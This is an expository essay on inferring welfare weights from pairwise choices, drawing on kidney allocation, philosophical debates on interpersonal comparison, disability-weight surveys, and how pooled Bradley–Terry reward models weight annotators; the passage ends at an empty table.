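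The method also assumes that welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, so a 10% rise counts as the same gain for a rich household as for a poor one. Suppose instead that a given percentage rise is worth 0.14% less for every 1% of extra income. If the whole gain in the formula shrinks with income in this way, the poor gain more, income no longer affects the weights, and the ranking stays the same. Björkegren and colleagues cite earlier work that could not reject the logarithm for Mexico, but a difference this small would be hard to rule out. The survey can't settle the question either, because a respondent who favours a poor household may be giving it priority or may think that 100 pesos does more good there. The random rollout provided excellent evidence about consumption, but Robbins's objection still applies to the step from consumption to satisfaction.

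To do the same for kidneys, a hospital would need to know how each kind of patient fares with and without a transplant, including the kinds its current rule turns away. It would also need a common measure for those outcomes and a list of the characteristics that may affect the weights. Ordinary preference data contain only the descriptions an annotator saw and the option he chose. Kidney scenarios provide more than most, because they often state how many years of life a transplant would add, but a year may be worth more to one patient than to another. Even perfect medical evidence would not be enough to recover the annotator's own weights, because he chose according to the gains he had in mind.

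### Different reasons for the same vote

To find out what annotators had in mind, researchers can ask them to explain their choices, as Keswani and colleagues did in online interviews between January and July 2024. They asked each of their 20 participants to imagine helping a hospital committee write rules for allocating kidneys. Participants first discussed which features of a patient should matter, then made three choices between two patients and gave their reasons. The descriptions covered years of life gained, dependents, obesity, working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and past serious crimes. The researchers built the first pair around two features that the participant had called relevant, so that each favoured a different patient. They took the other two pairs from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, where many people had changed their answers when they saw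 the same pair again.

All three explanations in the first table appear in the interviews. Ten participants wanted to help whoever would gain most, eight appealed to urgency, and nine wanted to give lower priority to patients for past conduct, such as crimes or heavy drinking. Two participants gave all three kinds of reason.

In the third pair, patient A had a dependent and would gain 10 years of life, while patient B had no dependents and would gain 20. One participant chose B for the extra years. Another chose A because A had waited longer, and a third chose A because 10 more years could mean leaving behind a young adult instead of a child. The two votes for A would be identical in a dataset, and neither participant said that A would gain more.

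Describing patients in more detail doesn't solve this, because people use the same feature for different reasons. Ten participants thought obesity mattered because it affects how well a transplant works, and two connected it with personal responsibility. Some treated smoking and drinking as evidence about whether a patient would look after the new kidney, while others held patients accountable for their past. A negative weight on drinking could therefore reflect a smaller expected gain from the transplant, a penalty for past behavior, or both.

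The formula at the start of this section also assumes that annotators have stable weights to recover. Some of the evidence supports this. Four participants added up points for each patient, and many said that weighting features best described their own approach, although they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much. But seven ignored differences they considered small. One of them ignored a two-year difference in waiting time and decided by a five-year difference in life gained. With the hypothetical weights from the first section, 0.2 for a year of life and 0.3 for a year of waiting, those differences are worth 0.6 and 1.0. A weighted sum would subtract the first from the second and predict that the patient who gains more years is chosen about 60 times in 100. Two other participants counted dependents only if the children, or the patient, were young. Four changed their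 minds during the interview about whether a feature mattered at all.

Another participant looked at years of life first, and at dependents only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means within five years, and three patients would gain 10, 13 and 16 years and have two, one and no dependents respectively. Under this rule, the first patient beats the second and the second beats the third because of their dependents, but the third beats the first because of the years gained. Each patient loses to one of the others, so no set of scores can reproduce all three choices, whatever weights and gains the scores contain.

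Twenty people making three choices each can't show how common such rules are, especially since the researchers picked two of the pairs because they were difficult. People may also not mention some of the considerations that influenced them.

### Is weighing benefits the same as comparing them?

So far we have assumed that Ann's gain has a size of its own, which the annotator then multiplies by a weight. The philosopher John Broome doubts that the size and the weight can be separated. In a passage from *Weighing Goods* that Nebel quotes, Broome argues that when we judge whose benefit counts for more, we are also determining whose benefit is greater. He writes, "Ethical judgements help to determine our metric of good".

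In *Lessons from economics*, Broome argues that if welfare is a quantity, we have to say what it means for one amount of it to be greater than another. He suggests that the greater amount is the one that counts for more when we weigh the two against each other. Within one life, for example, suppose it is better for Ann to have a half-working kidney for certain than an even chance of a full transplant or continued dialysis. The possible loss then counts for more than the possible gain, so perhaps it is the larger difference in her welfare. Broome concedes that this argument is weak alone, because risk might be bad for Ann in its own right. He thinks Harsanyi's theorem strengthens it, because the same utilities that rank each person's gambles also determine, when added together, which distribution of welfare is better.

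If Broome is right, the first two rows of the table describe one judgement in two ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the general form of the argument. A prioritarian might add up the square roots of people's welfare, while a utilitarian might say that those square roots *are* their welfare and add them up too. On the original numbers, both would give the kidney to Ann. They would also agree about every other pair of patients, so we couldn't tell them apart by looking at more choices. Broome (2015) therefore questions, in *Equality versus Priority*, whether prioritarianism is intelligible.

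The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends the prioritarian by arguing that a measure of welfare should be plausible independently of the moral ranking, and that taking square roots to make the two views match is rigging the measure. This is a fair reply if such a measure exists. Patients' own preferences between gambles are the obvious candidate, but using them creates a problem for the prioritarian. Suppose a lottery leaves either Ann at 80 and Ben at 20 or the reverse, with equal chances, and an alternative leaves both at 49 for certain. The lottery is better for both, since each has an expected welfare of 50. But the square roots add up to 13.4 under either result of the lottery and to 14 under the alternative, so the prioritarian chooses what is worse for each of them. Taking the square root of each person's expected welfare avoids this, but then the prioritarian prefers the lottery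 even though both of its possible results rank below the alternative.

Nebel rejects Broome's conclusion for a different reason. *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* (2022) argues that the weights in Harsanyi's formula have units, as prices do, rather than being pure numbers. Given a price per kilo of apples and a price per litre of milk, a shopper can say that the apples cost more than the milk without implying that there is a greater quantity of apples. Similarly, Ann's gain could contribute more to overall good than Ben's without being a larger amount of welfare. Broome's reading is therefore optional, because a person can accept the weighted sum and still deny that it compares the size of one person's benefit with another's.

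Even under Broome's definition, the third row of the table remains separate. An annotator who marks Ben down for drinking need not think that a kidney would benefit him less. Broome's definition covers the weighing of benefits, and he assumes an impartial standpoint from which it doesn't matter who has which level of welfare. To treat votes as measurements of benefit, a developer would first have to find the annotators who were impartial and considered only benefits, and the votes don't identify them. Otherwise Robbins's believer in caste could establish that his own caste benefits ten times as much just by choosing as if it did. Participants in the interviews also disagreed about the third pair, so if every vote fixed the size of the benefits, patient A's would be both larger and smaller than patient B's.

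Broome's argument removes part of the problem. For annotators who are impartial and consider only benefits, there may be no further fact about whether Ann's gain is larger or merely counts for more, and a hospital that accepts their judgement doesn't need one. But they can still be wrong about what the transplant would do. If an annotator chose Ann because he thought she would live another ten years, but her doctors expect five, he has a reason to reconsider. Treating his vote as the measure of her benefit would hide the mistake.

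## Do annotators judge other lives by those people's standards or by their own?

An annotator who knows what a transplant would do for a patient still has to judge how much it would matter to that patient. Suppose Ann and Ben both spend three afternoons a week on dialysis. Ann reads during her sessions and barely minds them, while Ben, who used to go hill walking in his free time, hates every hour. By the patients' own standards, Ben is worse off. But an annotator may picture himself on dialysis, with his own tastes, and conclude that it is equally bad for both.

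Harsanyi thought the patients' standards were the right ones. He proposed that an observer compare Ann's welfare with Ben's by imagining living in Ann's circumstances with Ann's tastes, then in Ben's circumstances with Ben's tastes, and asking which he would prefer. The answer is called an extended preference. Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, explains that the observer has to empathise so completely that he adopts the other person's preferences. Harsanyi based this on what he called the principle of acceptance, under which a person's interests depend on that person's own preferences and not on "what somebody else thinks is 'good for him'".

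*Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) explains how an extended ranking provides the link that Ann's and Ben's separate rankings lack. The extended ranking puts being Ann on dialysis and being Ben on dialysis in a single list, which is enough to compare their levels of welfare. If the observer also ranks lotteries over such lives, the von Neumann–Morgenstern method gives each life a number, and we can use the differences between these numbers to compare gains.

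### Would everyone make the same comparison?

If one annotator would rather be Ann and another would rather be Ben, their preferences don't show which patient is better off. Harsanyi and Arrow both thought that such disagreements would disappear if the lives were described fully enough. For example, two people might disagree about whether a life of adventure, with a taste for adventure, is preferable to a quiet life with a taste for quiet. Harsanyi argued that their tastes must have causes, such as genes and upbringing. He thought that once each life's description includes the causes of the tastes in it, nothing remains that could make the two people disagree.

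In *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, Broome (1993) replies that thinking about a cause doesn't free anyone from its influence. He would rather be an academic with an academic's values than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's values. He knows he wouldn't care about knowledge as he does now if he were a financial adviser, but he does care about it, so he prefers the academic life. He expects a financial adviser to have the opposite preference, and a longer description of each life would change neither person's values.

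Broome traces the mistake to a confusion between one formula that covers everybody and one preference that everybody shares. He imagines a person who cares about comfort, c, and excitement, e, and who leans further towards comfort as her age, t, increases:

U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e.

With 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, U is 3.85 at age 40 and 3.93 at age 60, so she seems to be better off when she is older. But dividing the formula by t/100 gives

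V = log c + (100/t − 1) log e,

which ranks every combination of comfort and excitement exactly as U does at any given age. V falls from 9.63 at age 40 to 6.55 at age 60. Her preferences determine how the combinations compare at each age, but they don't determine whether she is better off at 40 or at 60. The same is true if we replace her age with everything that makes Ann different from Ben. It also applies to a reward model that takes the annotator's age or background as an input. Such a model might predict everybody's choices correctly without containing any ranking that they share.

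Harsanyi and Arrow seem to have had another argument in mind. If an annotator took on all of Ann's characteristics, nothing of his own personality would be left, so her life would be just as good for him as it is for her, and the same goes for every other annotator. If people always prefer what would be better for them, all annotators must have the same extended preferences. Broome accepts everything except the last step. Ann's life can't be better than Ben's *because* some third person would prefer it. At most, rational and well-informed people might prefer whichever life is in fact better. But Broome doesn't think that he or the financial adviser is irrational or misinformed, and he doubts that every pair of lives has a correct ranking. He is sure that people can compare welfare, but thinks the comparison has to rest on something other than preferences.

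### Sympathy instead of empathy

Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, keeps extended preferences but rejects the idea that the observer imagines becoming someone else. One of his objections is that the observer can't take on some attributes. In an example of Adler's that Gandjour reports, an observer born in 1980 has to compare a life in the first century BC with one in the sixteenth century AD. On Adler's view, nobody born in either period could be her.

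Adler's other objection concerns preferences that people hold for moral reasons. Suppose five people have incomes of $20,000, $40,000, $60,000, $80,000 and $100,000. An observer who cares equally about all five might not mind which of them she is, since the same five incomes exist either way. But if everyone would like more money, the person with $20,000 is worse off than the person with $100,000, other things equal. Her indifference reflects her impartiality, so it isn't evidence about their welfare. This is a version of the identification problem from the previous section, and imagining oneself in another person's place doesn't remove it.

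Adler's observer asks what she would want for Ann if she cared about Ann, without pretending to be Ann. The observer may consider Ann's preferences but need not treat them as decisive. Different observers may reach different rankings, so Adler derives comparisons from many observers rather than from one shared ranking. This leaves the problem of how to combine their rankings.

This account describes what annotators do more realistically than Harsanyi's does, but it also lets the observer's own standards back in. Gandjour illustrates the danger with a parent who tells a child to eat spinach whether the child likes it or not. The parent is sympathetic but still judges by the parent's own standard. An annotator could likewise care about Ann and still decide that she ought to mind dialysis more than she does.

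Greaves and Lederman think Adler gave up empathy too quickly. Just as a patient can prefer being cured while knowing she will stay ill, somebody can prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus while knowing he is neither. He only has to rank pairs of a possible world and a person in it, so he doesn't have to imagine the impossible situation in which he and Victoria are the same person. They also object that Adler's account can't explain welfare in terms of preferences, because it turns an extended preference between two people's lives into a belief that one of them is better off. A hospital needn't mind this, because it would want an annotator to have a well-founded belief about which patient is worse off.

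### Greaves and Lederman's trilemma

Greaves and Lederman direct their main argument at people who use extended preferences to defend the view that welfare consists in getting what one prefers. On that view, the better of two lives for Ann is the one she would prefer if she were rational, informed and thinking of her own interests. It also fits the spirit of this view to say that Ann is better off than Ben if everybody would rather be Ann in her situation than Ben in his.

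These two rules can contradict each other. Suppose Ann and Ben can each have dialysis at home or in hospital, and each prefers home. Suppose also that everyone, including Ann and Ben, would rather be Ann in hospital than Ben at home, and would rather be Ben in hospital than Ann at home. Everyone's preferences are consistent, though Ann must think hospital is better for Ben, and Ben must think it is better for Ann. But the rules rank Ann at home above Ann in hospital, Ann in hospital above Ben at home, Ben at home above Ben in hospital, and Ben in hospital above Ann at home, which is circular.

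The principle of acceptance would prevent this by requiring everyone to rank Ann's possible lives as she does. Greaves and Lederman argue that defenders of extended preferences have three options, all unattractive.

- The defender can ask only that people know the facts and have consistent preferences. Acceptance then fails. An academic who thinks little of bankers' values might prefer being an academic who wishes she were a banker to being a banker who is glad of it. The theory would conflict with some people's preferences about their own lives.
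- The defender can add that rational preferences never go against the facts about who is better off. Acceptance then follows, but people may still disagree about Ann compared with Ben, and whenever they do, the two lives are incomparable. A single rational person who thought education was harmful would stop an educated life from being better than an otherwise identical uneducated one.
- The defender can require rational preferences to match those facts exactly. Everyone then agrees, but the explanation is circular. A preference is rational because it matches what is better, and a life is better because rational people prefer it.

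Greaves and Lederman accept that one person's welfare can be compared with another's. For example, if a $5 donation buys a mosquito net for a child in a malarial region, the donor loses far less than the child can expect to gain. Greaves and Lederman suggest basing comparisons on where a situation falls in each person's own ranking, or on the strength of people's desires.

The trilemma is a serious problem for a theory of what welfare is, but less of a problem for the use of annotators. A hospital can treat annotators' preferences as possible evidence that Ann is worse off, even though those preferences don't make her worse off. It then matters whether annotators agree with one another and with the patients.

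### Asking which person is healthier

The largest body of evidence on such agreement comes from the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much health people lose to each disease and injury. It measures this loss in disability-adjusted life years, each equal to one lost year of healthy life. To add years of illness to years lost through early death, the researchers give each health state a disability weight from 0 (full health) to 1 (a loss equivalent to death). Ten people who live for a year with a weight of 0.1 together lose one healthy year.

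According to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*, ten health experts set the 1996 weights by evaluating 483 health states. Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012), in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, replaced these with weights for 220 states based largely on the judgements of the general public. They interviewed 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 people answered an open web survey. In the household interviews, each respondent said which person was healthier in each of 15 random pairs, with the people described in short, non-medical language.

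*Disability weights for infectious diseases in four European countries* (Maertens de Noordhout, Devleesschauwer and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from a later survey that used the same method. One person has diarrhoea three or more times a day with occasional discomfort in the belly. The other has a low fever and mild discomfort, but no difficulty with daily activities. Depending on the version of the survey, respondents imagined the problems lasting either for a week or for the rest of both people's equally long lives.

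Probit regression turns these answers into scores. The chance that respondents call one person healthier than another depends on the difference between two scores, as in the Bradley–Terry model, but the probit model calculates that chance from a bell curve instead of the logistic formula. If 69% of respondents call a person in state A healthier than a person in state B, the gap between the two states' scores is 0.5. If 84% call B healthier than C, that gap is 1. The gap between A and C is then 1.5, so the model predicts that 93% will call A healthier than C. The regression finds the scores that best fit all of the thousands of answers.

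Like Bradley–Terry scores, these have no natural zero. To place them between 0 and 1, Salomon and colleagues asked some web respondents, for 30 of the states, which of two programmes had produced the greater overall health benefit. One had prevented 1,000 people from getting a rapidly fatal illness, and the other had prevented 1,500 to 10,000 people from getting a lifelong but non-fatal condition. If preventing 2,000 cases is as good as preventing 1,000 deaths, each case counts half as much as a death and the weight is 0.5. If it takes 10,000 cases, the weight is 0.1.

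The highest weights were 0.76 for acute schizophrenia and 0.71 for severe multiple sclerosis, and about a quarter of the states had weights below 0.05. Each survey's results correlated at 0.9 or higher with the results for all surveys combined, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. The combined results include each survey's own answers, so these figures somewhat overstate the agreement between countries.

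### How much do the answers depend on who is asked?

Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*, repeated the web survey in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden, with panels chosen to match each country's adults up to 65 in age, sex and education. Correlations between countries ranged from 0.86 (Italy and the Netherlands) to 0.94 (Hungary and Italy). Individual respondents were less consistent, giving the same answer about three times in four when the survey repeated a pair. Guessing would have produced the same answer half the time.

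Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues used the same answers to test which characteristics of respondents mattered, focusing on 74 health states related to infectious disease. They fitted models that gave each group its own scores, and compared them using a measure that rewards accurate prediction and penalises complexity. Separate scores for each country improved the model most, while separate scores by age, education or sex improved it much less. Separate scores for people who had a disease or injury did not improve it.

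Income made the largest difference within countries, with a correlation of only 0.89 between Italians on low and high incomes. Some of that difference is probably noise, because only 472 Italians were in the high-income group and each compared at most about 15 of the thousands of possible pairs. In Hungary, where over 2,000 respondents were in the high-income group, the lowest correlation between income groups was 0.94.

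Haagsma and Charalampous (2024), in *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*, surveyed 3,994 Dutch adults in June 2023. Each person compared 18 pairs of health states from a set of 210. The scores correlated at above 0.95 between groups defined by education, age, gender or chronic illness, and the Dutch weights correlated at 0.94 with the European ones. But of the 140 states that both studies covered, 76 had a Dutch weight outside the European study's margin of uncertainty. For example, dialysis for kidney failure had a weight of 0.556 in the Dutch study and 0.487 in the European one. A high correlation mostly shows that people agree about which conditions are severe and which are mild, and particular weights can still differ widely.

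The surveys provide much weaker evidence about how far apart the states are on the scale from full health to death. In the European study, raising the number of people helped by the second programme from 1,500 to 10,000 increased the share who chose it by only 12 to 19 percentage points, depending on education. Many people may have been answering at random. The researchers gave up on these questions and fitted their scores to the 2010 weights instead, and the Dutch researchers did the same with the 2013 weights. So neither study provides new evidence about how illness compares with death, and some of the differences between their results may come from the scales they borrowed. The programme questions had worked better in the original study, but 93% of its web respondents had higher education, compared with a quarter of respondents in the European study.

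*Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea* (Ock, Ahn and colleagues, 2016) shows how much the anchoring method matters. The researchers built four scales from surveys of about 5,900 Koreans.

| Method | Terminal illness, with medication | Mild infection | States with weights below 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salomon and colleagues' weights | 0.508 | 0.005 | 85.5% |
| Korea: pairs, with "full health" and "being dead" among the options | 0.733 | 0.111 | 30% |
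| Korea: pairs and health programmes | 0.376 | 0.232 | 98.6% |
| Korea: ratings from 0 to 100 | 0.637 | 0.221 | 22.3% |
| Korea: gambles between full health and death | 0.443 | 0.208 | 85% |

All five methods rank terminal illness as worse than a mild infection, so a hospital that gives priority to the sickest patient could use any of them to choose between the two. But on Salomon and colleagues' weights, a year of terminal illness is as large a health loss as about 100 years of mild infection, while on the Korean scales the equivalent is between 1.6 and 6.6 years. Whether curing one terminal illness does more good than curing fifty mild infections therefore depends on the method.

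### Health and welfare

Salomon and colleagues deliberately asked about health rather than welfare. They expected judgements of health to be more alike across cultures, because welfare also depends on things like family support and insurance. The same illness may do much more damage to a person's life in a country where people have no insurance to pay for treatment. So the agreement they found doesn't show that people would agree as much about who has the worse life.

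Some of the weights make little sense as measures of welfare. Infertility has a weight of 0.008 in the European study, although for a couple who want children it may be one of the worst things that ever happens to them. Profound intellectual disability has a weight of 0.213, less than the 0.298 for an episode of acute back pain. In the Dutch study it is 0.076, slightly lower than the weight for moderate intellectual disability. Haagsma and colleagues suggest that respondents may not think of some conditions as illnesses, and that short descriptions that don't name the disease may leave out too much.

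The European weights are 0.487 for a year on dialysis and 0.030 for a year with a transplanted kidney, so ten years with a transplant instead of dialysis would save 4.57 healthy years. The figure is the same for a patient who barely minds dialysis and one who hates it. Respondents couldn't have judged by either patient's standards, because the descriptions don't include what the person enjoys or wants.

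### The public's values or the patients'?

People who live with a condition know more about it than a stranger who has read 35 words about it. On Harsanyi's principle of acceptance, their view of their own lives should also count for more. Salomon and colleagues accept that patients know their own condition best, but caution that they know much less about the other conditions they would have to compare it with, and that some people with chronic conditions adapt so well that they may underestimate how much health they have lost. Health professionals were used in 1996 because they know about a wide range of conditions. The argument for asking the public is mainly democratic, since the weights inform public policy.

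Haagsma and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the weights given by medical experts and the public differed significantly. In *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum*, Santomauro, Erskine and colleagues (2025) write that people tend to underestimate the disability of their own health states. They cite Salomon and colleagues, who wrote more cautiously that adaptation could cause people to do this.

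The Dutch finding that chronic illness makes almost no difference doesn't contradict this, because respondents with a chronic illness were judging strangers, most of whom had conditions the respondents didn't have. That tests whether being ill changes how people see illness in general, but not whether dialysis patients see dialysis as other people do.

Whether patients "underestimate" the harm of their condition depends on whether they are rating their health or their welfare. If Ann says that dialysis does her little harm because she has learned to enjoy the afternoons, she may be wrong about her health and right about her welfare. Her life may be going better than Ben's even though her kidneys work no better than his. But she may also have stopped hoping for things that she would want again if she could have them, in which case her contentment is weaker evidence that her life is going well.

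Gabbe, Lyons and colleagues (2016), in *Disability weights based on patient-reported data from a multinational injury cohort*, calculated weights from 29,770 injured people's answers to EQ-5D, a standard health questionnaire. This replaces the short descriptions with reports from people who have had the injury. But researchers usually convert EQ-5D answers into a single number using values collected from the general public, so patients' descriptions of their own lives can still be valued by other people's standards.

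Autism shows why neither group's values are easy to use alone. The weight for autism without intellectual disability is 0.169. Santomauro and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions behind such weights may be simplistic and stigmatising, and that many autistic people object to calling autism a disability. But many of the same people need support, and health planners may overlook them if the calculation records no loss. Santomauro and colleagues recommend consulting autistic people when developing the descriptions and weights for future surveys.

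It is also hard to say which group's values would favour patients, because the answer can depend on which treatment they need. Suppose the public values a year on dialysis at 0.5 of a healthy year, dialysis patients value it at 0.7, and a transplant restores full health. Each year with a transplant instead of dialysis then gains 0.5 of a healthy year on the public's values and 0.3 on the patients', so the public's values make a stronger case for giving Ann a kidney. But if Ann needs an intensive care bed and will remain on dialysis afterwards, each year of life it saves counts as 0.5 on the public's values and 0.7 on the patients', so the public's values make a weaker case for giving her the bed.

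## When annotators' choices are pooled, whose count most?

Whether a hospital surveys patients or the public, the people who answer will disagree, and an allocator needs one set of scores. Developers usually produce it by pooling everybody's choices. Some annotators affect the scores more than others, even though nobody assigns them weights, partly because they answer more questions and partly because they choose more consistently. As the first section noted, annotators may be consistent because they care a great deal or only because they answer carefully.

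### Caring more or choosing more carefully

The Bradley–Terry model is the two-option case of the logit model, which economists use to estimate what people value from what they choose. Suppose an annotator values option A more than option B by an amount v, and each choice also contains a random error of typical size s. The chance that the annotator picks A is then

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−v/s)).

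The choices depend only on the ratio of v to s. An annotator with v = 2 and s = 1 picks A 88 times in 100, and so does one with v = 4 and s = 2. Repeating the question would measure the ratio more precisely but wouldn't separate v from s. Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere pointed out this problem to market researchers in 1993, and Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, show that it remains in much more complex models. Utility has no natural unit, so dividing a person's utility by that person's noise doesn't change the predicted choices, and the fitted weights therefore always combine tastes with consistency.

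An annotator's choices show how they trade years of life against years of waiting. An annotator with the first section's weights, 0.2 for a year of life and 0.3 for a year of waiting, picks Ann over Ben 73 times in 100. Another with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 makes the same trade-off but picks Ann 88 times in 100. Their choices don't show whether the second annotator cares twice as much about who gets the kidney or chooses with half as much noise.

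Choice noise includes anything that influences the annotator but isn't in the model. For example, two people in the kidney interviews counted dependents only in some families. A model with a single weight for dependents would treat their choices as partly random, and their fitted weights would probably shrink, even if they followed their rules perfectly and cared as much as anyone.

Some researchers have tried to estimate each person's noise by assuming how noise and tastes are distributed across a population. Hess and Train argue that this assumption then determines the estimates. If a model assumes that noise is lognormal and tastes are normal, its estimate of noise captures whatever variation looks more lognormal than normal.

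All this matters more because annotators don't seem to be equally noisy. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares how much each annotator's judgements varied within a theme with how much random answers would vary. Most annotators were more consistent than random answers would be, but consistency differed gradually from person to person, with no separate group of careless annotators for a developer to remove. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models one possible cause, which is that annotators don't take in everything relevant. Their choice rates then needn't reflect the judgement they would reach after full consideration.

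Consistency seems to carry some information about the strength of a preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of chatbot answers and could call one "much better" or only "slightly better". Ten of them repeated their judgements three days later without seeing their earlier ones, and they preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Judgements of "much better" were more consistent. But a careful annotator with a mild preference may be as consistent as a careless one with a strong preference. Kaufmann and colleagues look for further evidence of strength in response times and in agreement between annotators. They call both signals noisy and confounded, and use them only to rank comparisons by likely strength.

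### Five mild preferences against one firm one

Six patients each choose many times between opening a dialysis unit in the evening and opening it in the morning. Five of them choose evening 60% of the time, and the sixth chooses morning 95% of the time. If the developer pools the answers, evening gets (5 × 60% + 5%)/6 = 50.8% of the choices and therefore the higher score.

The developer could instead fit a Bradley–Terry model to each patient separately. The fitted gap is then the log-odds of that patient's choices, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of choosing evening and the chance of choosing morning. It is 0.405 for each of the five and −2.944 for the sixth. The average is (5 × 0.405 − 2.944)/6 ≈ −0.15, so morning now has the higher score.

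| Method | Each of the five adds | The sixth adds | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per patient | +1 | −1 | +4 | Evening |
| Pooling (chance of choosing evening, minus ½) | +0.10 | −0.45 | +0.05 | Evening |
| Averaging log-odds | +0.405 | −2.944 | −0.92 | Morning |

Pooling gives the sixth patient 4.5 times as much influence as any of the others, but it also limits every patient's contribution to 0.5. Even if he chose morning every time, he could only produce a tie, however badly he needed morning sessions. Pooling therefore favours large groups. Averaging log-odds has no such limit, so it favours whoever is most decisive or most consistent. If the sixth patient chose morning 99.9% of the time, he would add −6.9, enough to outweigh 17 patients like the other five.

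Which method serves the patients better depends on why the sixth patient is so consistent. If all six have the same choice noise, his preference is about seven times as strong as anyone else's, and morning sessions do more good. If he cares no more than the others but has a seventh of their noise, all six would give the same answers as in the first case, but the true gaps would add up to 5 × 0.405 − 0.405 = 1.62 in favour of evening sessions.

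Pooling also gives more weight to people who answer more questions. If the sixth patient gave twice as many answers as each of the others, evening's share would fall to 44% and morning would win. Fitting each patient separately avoids this, but when a patient chooses morning 20 times out of 20, no finite gap fits best, because a larger gap always makes those choices more probable. Developers can add a penalty for large weights to get a finite answer, but the size of the penalty then helps determine how much the most consistent patient counts.

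### Why a pooled model ranks options by Borda score

With three or more options, no set of scores may fit the pooled choices exactly. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) treat pooling as a plain average of annotators' choice probabilities, with everyone's noise set to 1 "for simplicity". In one of their examples, the pooled choices are circular, with two-thirds favouring the first option over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. As with the circular kidney choices in the third section, no set of scores fits all three comparisons, so the model can only approximate them.

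Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that if the developer has unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs and gives every option its own score, the compromise is the Borda ranking from the first section, which orders options by average win rate.

The proof shows that, at the best fit, each option's average predicted win rate equals its average win rate in the data. Raising an option's score raises its predicted win rates, so if their average were below the average in the data, a higher score would improve the fit, and if it were above, a lower score would. An option with a higher score also has a higher predicted win rate against any given opponent, so the scores rank the options in the same order as the averages in the data. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

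The averages can match even when the predictions for particular pairs are wrong. Suppose the dialysis unit adds a third option, afternoon sessions. The five patients choose morning over afternoon 95% of the time and evening over afternoon 97%. The sixth, whom evenings suit worst, chooses morning over afternoon 80% of the time and evening over afternoon 17%. The table gives the pooled results if the developer shows every pair equally often.

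| Choice | Share of pooled choices | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Evening over morning | 50.8% | 46.9% |
| Evening over afternoon | 83.4% | 87.3% |
| Morning over afternoon | 92.5% | 88.6% |

Averaged across both columns, evening's win rate is 67.1% and morning's is 70.8%. The model therefore ranks morning first, although most direct choices between the two favour evening. Adding afternoon gives the sixth patient more influence, even though nobody's preference between morning and evening has changed. The other five patients reject afternoon almost as often in favour of morning as in favour of evening, while his two rates differ by 63 percentage points. The ranking also depends on how often the developer shows afternoon. If it makes up less than about 8% of the options drawn for comparison, evening stays first.

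The theorem need not hold for an allocator that scores patients by a handful of features, because it can't set each patient's score independently. Halpern and colleagues describe a worse failure in such models. Even if every annotator prefers one option to another, the fitted weights can rank the two in the opposite order, because the same weights must also fit all the other comparisons.

### The same choices, different welfare

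Even a model that fits the pooled choices perfectly might not identify the option that does the most good. Suppose 100 patients choose between evening and morning sessions. For 20 of them, evening is worth 1 and morning is worth 0. For the other 80, morning is worth 0.1 and evening is worth 0. Gölz and colleagues use a formula in which β sets how closely choices follow utility. With β = 5, the 20 patients choose evening 99% of the time and the 80 choose it 38% of the time. Evening therefore gets 50% of the pooled choices, even though total welfare is 20 with evening sessions and 8 with morning sessions.

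Swapping evening and morning throughout the example leaves the pooled choices evenly split, but morning sessions are now worth 20 and evening sessions 8. A population that didn't care which it got would also split evenly. This happens because the link between utility and choice is a curve. A utility gap of 0.1 raises the chance of choosing the better option from 50% to 62%, but a gap of 1, ten times as large, raises it only to 99%. Halpern and colleagues note that the problem arises for any link that isn't a straight line.

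Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a similar result for annotators who always choose what they prefer. If the data don't show who made each choice, a method can't always rank options by average utility, even with unlimited comparisons. They give the example of a chatbot that advises students applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so a model trained on the pooled choices mentions it less. This spares most users a small inconvenience, but some students miss information they need to pay for college. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

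They also identify a case in which pooling works. If people's utilities vary randomly around the average in the same way for every option, the pooled model ranks options by average utility. That assumption reasonably describes small, scattered differences in taste, but it doesn't fit the Pell Grant example, where a group of users has an unusually large stake in one option.

Recording who made each choice would help. If each of the 100 patients answered the same question twice, the 20 would nearly always repeat their answer and the 80 would change theirs almost half the time. The developer could then see which option the consistent group prefers. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the whole mix of preferences in a population. But inferring a strong preference from a consistent one would still require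 assuming that everyone is equally noisy.

### How much welfare can pooling lose?

Gölz and colleagues measure the possible loss with a ratio they call distortion. For a given population, they divide the average utility of the best option by the average utility that a method achieves. The method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio across all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means that no welfare is lost, and a distortion of 2 means that people may get, on average, only half the welfare they could have had.

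If each person makes a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

D = (β/2) × (1 + exp(−β))/(1 − exp(−β)).

The proof extends the example of the 100 patients to many options. One option is worth 1 to a minority and nothing to everyone else, while each of the others is worth a little to the majority. Every comparison splits evenly, so the data don't show which option is the valuable one, and a method can only guess. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of the pooled Bradley–Terry model is at most D squared when the model is free to choose any option.

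| β | Chance of choosing an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for the pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|
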